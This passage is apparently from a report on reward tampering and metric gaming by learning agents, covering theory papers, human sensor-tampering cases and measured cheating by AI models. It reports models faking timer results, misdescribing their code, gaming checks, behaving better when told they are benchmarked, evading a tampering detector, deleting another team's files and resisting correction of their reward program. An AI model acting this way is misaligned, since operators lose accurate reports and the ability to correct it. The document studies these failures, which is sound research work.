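The researchers tested this in a small grid world where one false square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four honest squares worth 0.9 each, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. A quantilising agent observed about the same reward and had a true average of 0.77, although the results varied widely between runs. With only one honest square, its true reward ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, depending on the threshold. The method assumes that honest ways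 to score well outnumber false ones. That seems plausible for a plant with thousands of reasonable settings and one bad valve. It seems much less plausible once the false savings are far larger than any honest ones and the threshold has risen toward them.

### Drawing the paths to the reward

Corrupt states simply exist in that model, and the agent may or may not visit them. In the later paper on reward tampering, which gave the Super Mario example, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to examine when an agent has a reason to cause the corruption. In these diagrams, boxes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what.

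An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. In the plant, the operator wants the agent to use the path that runs from its decision to the chillers, the electricity used, the meter reading and then the reward. If the agent also controls a valve beside the thermometer, or can change the meter's settings, another path runs from its decision to the condition of the instrument, the reading and then the reward.

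The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, not by how much. The diagram identifies where an agent could have an incentive to tamper, but we need numbers like those in the inequality to tell whether the agent has one.

A lock on the meter cabinet physically blocks one way for an agent to tamper with the reading. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation and encryption to hold against increasingly capable agents, so they look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, even when it can.

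One proposed remedy for reward tampering is to have the agent judge its plans with the current reward program. Suppose the agent could raise the baseline tomorrow from 10,000 to 12,000 kWh. An ordinary agent would count this as 2,000 kWh of extra savings, but an agent that scores tomorrow's plant with today's program would count no extra savings, because that program still uses the 10,000 kWh baseline.

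As a side effect, the agent may have a reason to stop anyone from changing its program, including an engineer who wants to fix a mistake, because tomorrow's program will steer tomorrow's actions. A variant avoids this by planning as though today's program would govern all later actions, even though it won't. The paper illustrates the difference with a small puzzle in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial program rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, and the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent does best by making both objects rewarding and collecting everything. An agent that protects its current program avoids the user and collects rocks. The variant leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds.

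Measurement tampering needs a different remedy, because an intact reward program will still reward a false reading. One proposal is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the situation. If the agent has opened a bypass valve and knows that the building is getting water at 9°C, a reward based on that knowledge gives no credit for a thermometer that shows 7°C. This works in theory, but the agent's estimate must include the true temperature, and the operator must read the estimate correctly. Both are hard to ensure with a large neural network. If the operator misreads the estimate, the agent can be rewarded for states of its own network that merely look like success.

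### Asking about one action while taking another

Three training methods try to apply such ideas by changing what the agent learns from, without changing the meter.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at every step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to score how good the other would be, including its long-term consequences. Training uses only that score.

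Suppose a supervisor would score an honest setting 9 and opening the bypass valve 0, but opening the valve adds 15 to any score recorded while it is open. Ordinary training compares 15 for opening the valve with 9 for the honest setting, so it reinforces opening the valve. With decoupled approval, if the valve is open, asking the supervisor about opening it gives a score of 15, and asking about the honest setting gives 24. If the valve is shut, the scores are 0 and 9. The honest setting scores 9 more in both cases, so on average training favours it.

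The argument holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to the score for every question. It fails if an action specifically raises the scores of questions about that action, for example by persuading the supervisor that the action is wonderful. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent gathers apples. The distance between two movable blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its own score by pushing a block.

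| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval matched the tampering rate of the agent whose reward was out of reach, but its return was about 7% lower. The agent with the out-of-reach reward had nothing to gain from the blocks and presumably knocked into them by accident. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, and decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%. The two approval rows come from policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, while the other rows come from Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. When the approval agents used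 Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

When the researchers tried the detector on a separate agent, it flagged every episode in which that agent tampered. But when they used it as a penalty during training, the agent being trained learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Training against a detector therefore lowers $p$ in the inequality, so $p$ isn't a fixed property of the detector.

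For a live plant, the main obstacle is finding a suitable supervisor. The approval scores in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and an operator with a doubtful meter has no true rewards to train such a network on. The meter can't supply the scores instead, because it has no reading for an action that nobody took. Training would also be far too slow, since the experiment's 100 million steps would take about 950 years at one decision every five minutes.

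### Giving no credit for what happens later

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address tricks that need some preparation. An agent trained in the ordinary way gets credit for an early step that makes a later reward possible. With MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

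$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Nothing that happens after an action changes the reward for it. The agent can still take actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

One of the experiments is a small model of sensor tampering. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera's view with one box, then scores with both. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so it benefits only an agent that gets credit for later rewards. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole and stopped.

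The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent optimised. The agent was more likely to block the camera with longer horizons. When they added noise to the approval, a fully short-sighted agent did the intended task less reliably, and a somewhat longer horizon restored its performance without leading it to block the camera again. Some horizons therefore worked without leading to cheating, but nobody knows how wide that range would be in a real plant. The approval here also started from a policy that already did the task properly.

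In one of two other experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate tests. The MONA-trained model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In the other, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide the loan from its rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but described identical finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The MONA-trained model did about as well as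 possible without using nationality.

In the variation of the loan experiment that matters most for live rewards, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with an outcome. They let a fixed model finish the task and used its result as the approval, and the hidden signalling came back. Next week's meter reading is also an outcome, so an operator who uses it as the approval for today's action brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

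MONA does not prevent tricks that work within a single step. If a bypass valve lowers the reading within the same five-minute step, the immediate reward includes the false saving. The chiller agent in the live trials already chose its settings by predicting only the next 15 minutes, so it had little incentive to prepare a trick hours ahead. It could still have exploited a thermometer error that took effect immediately.

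MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In a plant, an odd mix of pump and tower settings that saves electricity immediately would still earn its reward, but an odd way of storing cold overnight, whose benefit comes later, would be rewarded only if an overseer believed in it beforehand. The paper presents MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people cannot follow, and does not recommend it for the systems of its time.

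### Staying close to a controller people trust

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people trust a metric because it has tracked the real goal under familiar behaviour. It calls a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a trusted "base" policy reaches. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a worse true result than the base policy did.

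The remedy is to penalise the new policy for straying. The paper proves a lower bound on its true improvement. If $\Delta$ is the improvement in true reward and $\tilde{\Delta}$ the improvement in measured reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and the measured reward has improved by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 0.5, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.82. If $\chi^2$ is 20, the bound is −0.42, and the true result may be worse than before.

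The measure covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its individual actions, because small differences in actions can add up. In the paper's insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The researchers compared policies in four simulated environments, listed below with the true reward for each. Higher rewards are better, so a negative number closer to zero is an improvement.

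| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying close | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all four settings. In the traffic setting, the proxy was average speed, and the agent blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. Optimising the proxy while staying close to the base policy beat the base policy in all four. It captured about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin control, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator.

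These results probably slightly overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and an operator can't do that without knowing the true reward. The theory suggests a setting based on the correlation, which an operator could estimate by checking the meter carefully while the old controller runs the plant. Only the tomato puzzle, where one square makes every plant look watered, resembles measurement tampering. The other three are examples of metric gaming, where the proxy leaves something out.

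The bound applies only if the new policy keeps to situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces. This protects well against an agent opening a valve that the old controller never opened, but it also excludes good settings that the old controller never used. The old controllers in the chiller trials hardly varied their settings, so an agent kept close to them would have been unlikely to tamper but would also have had trouble finding the 9% and 13% savings.

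### Can users correct the reward as they go?

Silver and Sutton, in their case for learning from experience, propose keeping the live measurements and letting people adjust how the system combines them. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would turn signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a single reward number. If the user was unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the network. A little human feedback can therefore direct a lot of learning from measurements, and people can correct a badly chosen goal before the agent has pursued it too far.

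Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that putting user feedback in charge of a metric, such as a fitness tracker's readings, leaves the central problem unsolved. An agent rewarded according to the tracker can gain by interfering with it. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction instead, the agent can gain by deceiving or pressuring the user.

The formal results support much of this objection. User feedback adds a source of information, and the corrupted-reward model implies that another source can be decisive, but it has to be independent of the corrupted one. A tenant who complains of a warm room provides evidence that the thermometer can't. A manager who sees a false reading of 1,500 kWh saved on the energy dashboard and clicks "satisfied" repeats the meter's error, and the feedback then gives that reading more weight. Satisfaction with results is also an outcome,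 and the loan experiment showed what can happen when approval depends on outcomes. Everitt and colleagues describe reward learning as safe from this kind of influence when its expected result is the same whatever the agent does, and an ordinary feedback button does not meet that condition.

One of several readers who questioned Byrnes's argument suspected that companies will have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, so the tools for solving it would arrive along with the capabilities. The reader cited two models from early 2025 as evidence, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Byrnes partly agreed about such models. He expected developers to keep noticing bad behaviour and training it away, and thought o3's dishonesty was a minor flaw that would soon disappear. He was concerned about future systems that learn continuously and get nearly all their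 behaviour from reinforcement learning, whereas language models get most of theirs from human text.

Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning must produce an agent that pursues reward itself, and suggested that it might produce a bundle of habits instead. People seem to be like this, the reader argued, since a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved a great theorem. Byrnes replied that proving theorems is not one of the brain's basic rewards, so the refusal is no exception to his account. He added that it makes little difference whether a system thinks explicitly about its reward or has acquired habits that serve it, since the behaviour is the same. That seems right for a trained plant controller, because a policy that uses a bad valve setting out of habit does the same damage as one that chooses it deliberately to raise its reward.

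One reader replied that developers would patch one loophole after another until the system behaved well in every case they had tried, and then meet a case they had not. That reply fits the evidence best. Much like the system the reader described, the detector in the apple-gathering experiment made no mistakes on the agent its makers tested it on, but an agent that trained against it learned to evade it. The expectation of a quick fix for language models has not held up well so far either, judging by how recent models behaved in the COBALT study.

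## Altering what the instrument reads

Most of the evidence on tampering so far comes from proofs and small simulated worlds, where a researcher decides what the agent can reach. The clearest physical cases on record involve people, who have long tampered with real instruments.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events, including each day's highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, it settled those bets using readings from a single sensor, according to Euronews (2026). The sensor belongs to the French weather service, Météo-France, and stands near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport.

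On the evening of April 6, the sensor's reading jumped by about 4°C. On April 15 it jumped again. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it shot up from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the day's high. (Euronews dates the second one to April 19, but the station data show April 15.)

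Somebody had bet on both spikes. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) puts the winnings on the first spike at $14,000, while Euronews gives almost €30,000. On April 15 a trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds imply a chance of about 0.5% for such a warm day.

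The evidence that someone tampered with the sensor is strong. Humidity at the station plunged at about the same time as the spike, as it does when someone heats air without adding water, though a gust of warm, dry air would have the same effect. Stronger evidence comes from the analytics firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data.

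It is much less clear who did it and how. The hairdryer in many headlines began as a guess on weather forums, where others thought a lighter was more likely. The April 15 trader had bet about 20 times more than usual and later deleted the account, which is suspicious but doesn't show that anyone was at the sensor.

The case then moved to Paris, where the cybercrime unit of the prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. The regulator still wrote only that the sensors "may have been hacked". It also objected that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, which presumably makes it harder to connect a bet to a person. Mamudi (2026) reported in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* that the regulator had ordered internet providers to block the site by July 20.

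The trick took little effort because the bet was on the day's highest temperature. A single reading sets that figure, so a few minutes of warm air could settle a contract covering 24 hours. If people had been betting on the day's average, holding the thermometer 5°C too high for half an hour would have moved the result by only 0.1°C. Cooling plants produce both kinds of number. An energy total adds up every kilowatt-hour, so anyone falsifying it has to keep at it all day. But many electricity tariffs also charge for the month's highest demand, and a meter that misses one peak can lower that charge for the whole month.

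On April 19, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget. The new contracts still depended on one sensor, although comparing readings with those from neighbouring stations would have exposed both spikes.

Polymarket tied about $1.4 million in bets on the two days to a Météo-France thermometer, a use Météo-France never chose. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station's readings for takeoffs and landings, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who reported the anomaly, warned that errors in them can be dangerous. An operator who starts rewarding an agent based on an existing sensor similarly ties a reward to readings that other people already rely on, including whoever set the plant's alarms.

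### Volkswagen's software

Regulators used to test a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds while an analyser sampled the exhaust. Volkswagen didn't tamper with the analyser, but it sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helps to identify a test because the steering wheel hardly moves when a car runs on rollers.

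When these signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The notice covered about 480,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports on reverse-engineering the engine software. One part of the code checked the distance the car had covered since starting against the distances in known test schedules. If the distance deviated from all of them, the code classified the car as being on a road. The researchers found a probable test detector in more than 400 versions of the software.

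This is metric gaming, although people often call it tampering. The analyser's readings were accurate because the cars really did have low emissions on the rollers, so a more accurate analyser would have passed the same cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), at West Virginia University, exposed the problem by putting portable analysers in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only when regulators would not certify its next year's models.

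A live reward has an advantage here, because the meter runs all the time and there is no separate test to detect. The advantage shrinks if the operator relies on periodic audits to catch what the meter misses. If an inspector comes on the first Monday of every month, or always puts the plant into the same test mode, a controller can learn to recognise the inspections without anyone programming it to. If behaving well raises the reward during inspections but lowers it at other times, training can produce a policy that behaves well only when the plant is being inspected.

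### Air-quality stations in China

For years, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and reported it to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. One target was the number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index was at or below 100. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined the reported values around that threshold. Accurate readings would not drop off sharply just above 100, but about half of the cities reported suspiciously few days in that range. The suspicious reports tended to fall on days when outsiders would have had the most trouble noticing anything odd.

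The government then automated the system in stages, beginning in 2012, so that stations sent their readings straight to the centre in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the change as a natural experiment in *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* A new data link does not make the air dirtier, so if earlier reports had been accurate, reported pollution should not have changed on the day a city switched. The researchers made 654 separate comparisons of readings from just before and just after the switch.

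After automation, reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump. A 35% rise implies that the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some of that gap may have come from poor measurement rather than fraud, since automation changed more than officials' ability to edit the figures. Whatever the cause, online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been buying too little protection because they believed the old reports.

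After automation prevented officials from changing the recorded data, some interfered at the point where air enters the instrument.

An environmental official in Xi'an kept a key to a monitoring station while helping to move it in 2016, and memorised its computer's password. The official and several colleagues repeatedly went in and stuffed the air sampler with cotton, which filtered out particles before the instrument could count them. They later deleted the surveillance video. A court sent them to prison for damaging a computer information system, and China's Supreme People's Court published the case as a guide for other judges. The French complaint, over what may have been a burst of hot air, uses almost the same legal category, tampering with an automated data processing system.

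In Linfen, Shanxi province, people working for the city's environmental chief interfered with six air-monitoring stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. They blocked the samplers or sprayed them with water. A court convicted 16 people in 2018.

Cases involving water can also be hard to classify. In January 2018, photographs from Shizuishan, in Ningxia, showed an environmental bureau's building, which had an air monitor, coated in thick ice because a truck had been spraying mist around it. Officials said the truck was suppressing dust. Mist does remove particles from the air, so the monitor may have correctly measured the air that reached it, but the rest of the city got no cleaner. An agent that controls a vent near a thermostat could similarly cool the thermostat and leave the room warm.

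In all the Chinese cases, the people responsible for the outcome also had access to the instrument, as an agent with a live reward often does.

### From people to machines

Nobody has documented an AI agent tampering with a physical sensor in a working plant. The closest case is the chiller agent that learned to work around a disagreement between two thermometers, but it had not caused the disagreement.

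The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring. Few learning agents control plants, and the ones in published trials could change only a short list of settings. A case might also go unnoticed, since a chiller's thermometer rarely has many people watching it. The Paris spikes came to light quickly because members of the weather association Infoclimat, traders and an insurance specialist were all watching one thermometer.

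In an old laboratory experiment, an automatic search exploited its physical surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The program connected real transistors in random ways, scored each circuit on its output, and kept and varied the best ones.

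Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. The instrument accurately measured an alternating signal at the output, but that signal would have disappeared in a room without computers.

Random variation and a score were enough to produce this metric gaming. It also depended on real hardware, because no programmer would have thought to include stray signals in a simulated circuit. Testing the same search in simulation therefore would not have revealed the problem.

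### Running time as a reward

Most documented cases of AI systems falsifying a physical measurement concern time. Running time is an attractive live reward for models that write software because a computer can measure it easily and nobody has to rate the code. The quantity to be measured is how long the whole job takes, and the instrument is a timer, which is also software and often runs on the same machine as the program it measures.

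In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. The reward was the speedup on real hardware, which is the original program's running time divided by the new one's. The timer covered only part of the chip's activity, and 82 of the 250 programs the model wrote moved work outside that part, so the timer stopped while the chip was still busy. The average program appeared to run 18 times as fast as the original.

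A minority of false results can dominate such an average. If 168 programs really ran 1.5 times as fast and the other 82 appeared to run 50 times as fast, the average would be about 17. A later version of the paper reports an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The median better reflects what a typical program gained, and it would have been less sensitive to the fault.

Other programs solved a smaller problem than the one the researchers had set, or returned a stored answer instead of calculating a new one. These are cases of metric gaming, because the timer was accurate but the programs hadn't done the assigned work. The main exploit is closer to the border between metric gaming and altering what the instrument reads. The timer accurately measured the part of the chip it covered, much as the hypothetical plant's meter accurately measured everything except the fans.

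The researchers repaired the timer so that it waited for all the work to finish. They also had a second language model examine the code whenever the reward jumped, and it recognised more than 60% of the exploits. A third measure limited how much an unusually high score could influence training. With such a limit, a program that appears 100 times as fast gets little more reward than one that really is three times as fast, even if the 100-fold speedup is real.

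*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) looked at models that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was testing rather than training. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, several of which asked for faster code. In some runs it tampered with the timing measurement, so that a program looked fast regardless of how long it took.

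On a larger set of general software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. The rate was probably higher in the research tasks because the model could usually see the code that calculated its score. This fits the human cases, in which people obtained a key and a password before using cotton to alter the readings. The difference also suggests that operators can reduce tampering considerably by hiding the scoring code from an agent, although an agent that can explore the computer may find it anyway.

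Misunderstanding explains little of this cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference, whereas telling a model what the designer intended in the boat-race puzzle had improved its behaviour a great deal.

Timing exploits have continued in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to make a program faster, in a task with a known scoring weakness. Peralice set the target higher than usual so that an honest solution would have trouble reaching it. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the timer measured, and it tuned its code to the particular test cases.

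Cheating can also distort the numbers that people use to judge AI progress. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. (METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours in any case.)

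### How often current models cheat

In August 2026, METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that the OpenAI agents responsible had mainly been trying to learn how they were being scored.

The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

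| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights, which a plant operator might prefer because they can run on site, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in these figures mean little because the confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, so a model can be capable without cheating often.

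Besides interference with the scorer, Gray Swan's figures count actions that reach a goal in a self-defeating way or cross a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The reading of free space afterwards was accurate. This kind of cheating may be the more common worry for an operator, and guarding the instrument does not prevent it.

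Other tests give different rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill and found that every model attempted it. Each model had 475 runs, and the rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which includes chances to tamper with the functions that evaluate the work, the rates for 13 older models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. These tests use different tasks and definitions, so a model's rate in one is a poor guide to its rate in another.

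An operator can't rely on the agent to disclose its cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs on peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 described its solution falsely, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected that the grading software was raising false alarms.

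Reports from ordinary use are plentiful but weak evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified them. They also come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers gather, so they would probably miss incidents involving physical equipment such as boilers.

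Faisal reports that research Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that holds for live rewards, an operator who trains a language model on a faulty meter could end up with a model that misbehaves more seriously, as well as a wrong energy total.

A low cheating rate in a recognisable test may not carry over to a plant, where the model has no sign that anyone is checking. Volkswagen's cars likewise polluted less when their software detected an emissions test. In a scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one scenario, and peralice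 calls it very tentative. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 scored well in Gray Swan's tests because it recognised them.

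## Missing readings and baselines

A reward can be wrong even when the meter is accurate and its data intact. The reward also depends on which readings the reward program counts, how it handles missing ones and, if it rewards savings, what baseline it compares the readings with. An agent that can influence any of these choices can raise its reward without falsifying a measurement.

### Learning from users' reactions

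Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It trains the agent's model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to the model's work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). A coding agent's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions isn't, so Cursor uses real customers' responses.

Cursor turns its customers' actions into reward signals, and part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes to their code. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions, updates the model's weights, and releases the new version to customers if it passes Cursor's own tests. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being updated. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make it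 easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

This method produced modest gains when Cursor tested it on live users with Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formatted request, called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Discarded examples couldn't earn a negative reward, so the model learned to send broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

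Suppose a model gets 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and can solve 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If it tries them all, it solves 62, and its measured success rate is 62%. If it sends a broken call on every hard task and the program discards those calls, it solves only 54, but its measured success rate is 90%. To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as negative examples. That would lower the second rate to 54%, so the model would score higher by trying the hard tasks.

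Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so a flat penalty for questions would have done harm. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed. The share of responses with edits was falling steeply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward function.

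Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas a real user who wants to get something done will object, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. They have a point, since a user who gets a broken tool call instead of a working program has reason to complain. But the complaint only helps if it affects the reward. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, where users had been served worst, and it caught the fall in edits through its own monitoring rather than through user complaints. Users who quietly give up don't send a dissatisfied follow-up either.

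The reported 2.28% gain needs some care for the same reason. A larger share of a model's edits will survive if it makes only safe ones, so the gain would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits the model attempted.

### How discarding failures changes the goal

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that never enter its training data. When training makes failed attempts less likely, it makes other outputs more likely, including broken calls, and nothing in the remaining data makes those less likely again.

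Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out the mathematics of a closely related problem, in which answers hit a length limit before they are finished. They studied a common training method that uses two networks, an actor that writes the answers and a critic that predicts how much reward an answer to a given question will earn. Training makes an answer more likely if it earns more than the critic predicted. Researchers often leave out unfinished answers because their scores are noisy.

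If unfinished answers earn nothing, the average reward on a question is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(C) \times \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

where $P(C)$ is the probability that the model finishes and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ is the average reward of the answers it does finish. Zhou and colleagues proved that if both networks ignore unfinished answers, and the critic's forecasts are accurate, training raises only the second factor. $P(C)$ can fall toward zero without any penalty.

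It did so in their experiment, which trained a model on 200 programming problems. When the actor and the critic were both trained only on finished answers, those answers got better, but the unfinished share approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. When both were trained on every answer, the reward repeatedly collapsed. The best of the three versions trained the actor only on finished answers and the critic on all of them.

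Suppose half of the answers finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest earn nothing. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts a reward of 0.6, so training discourages an answer that finishes and scores 0.5. If the critic is trained on all the answers, it predicts 0.3, and training encourages that same answer. Training with this second critic still produced a spike of unfinished answers late in the run, which Zhou and colleagues reduced with further changes to the critic.

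A blunter option is to count every unfinished answer as a failure. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that this made answers more efficient without harming later training, despite the risk of punishing good reasoning that hit the length limit and teaching the model to be brief instead of right. In an early stage of that project, overall accuracy rose over the first 100 steps while accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply, so anyone tracking only the finished answers would have thought the model was getting worse.

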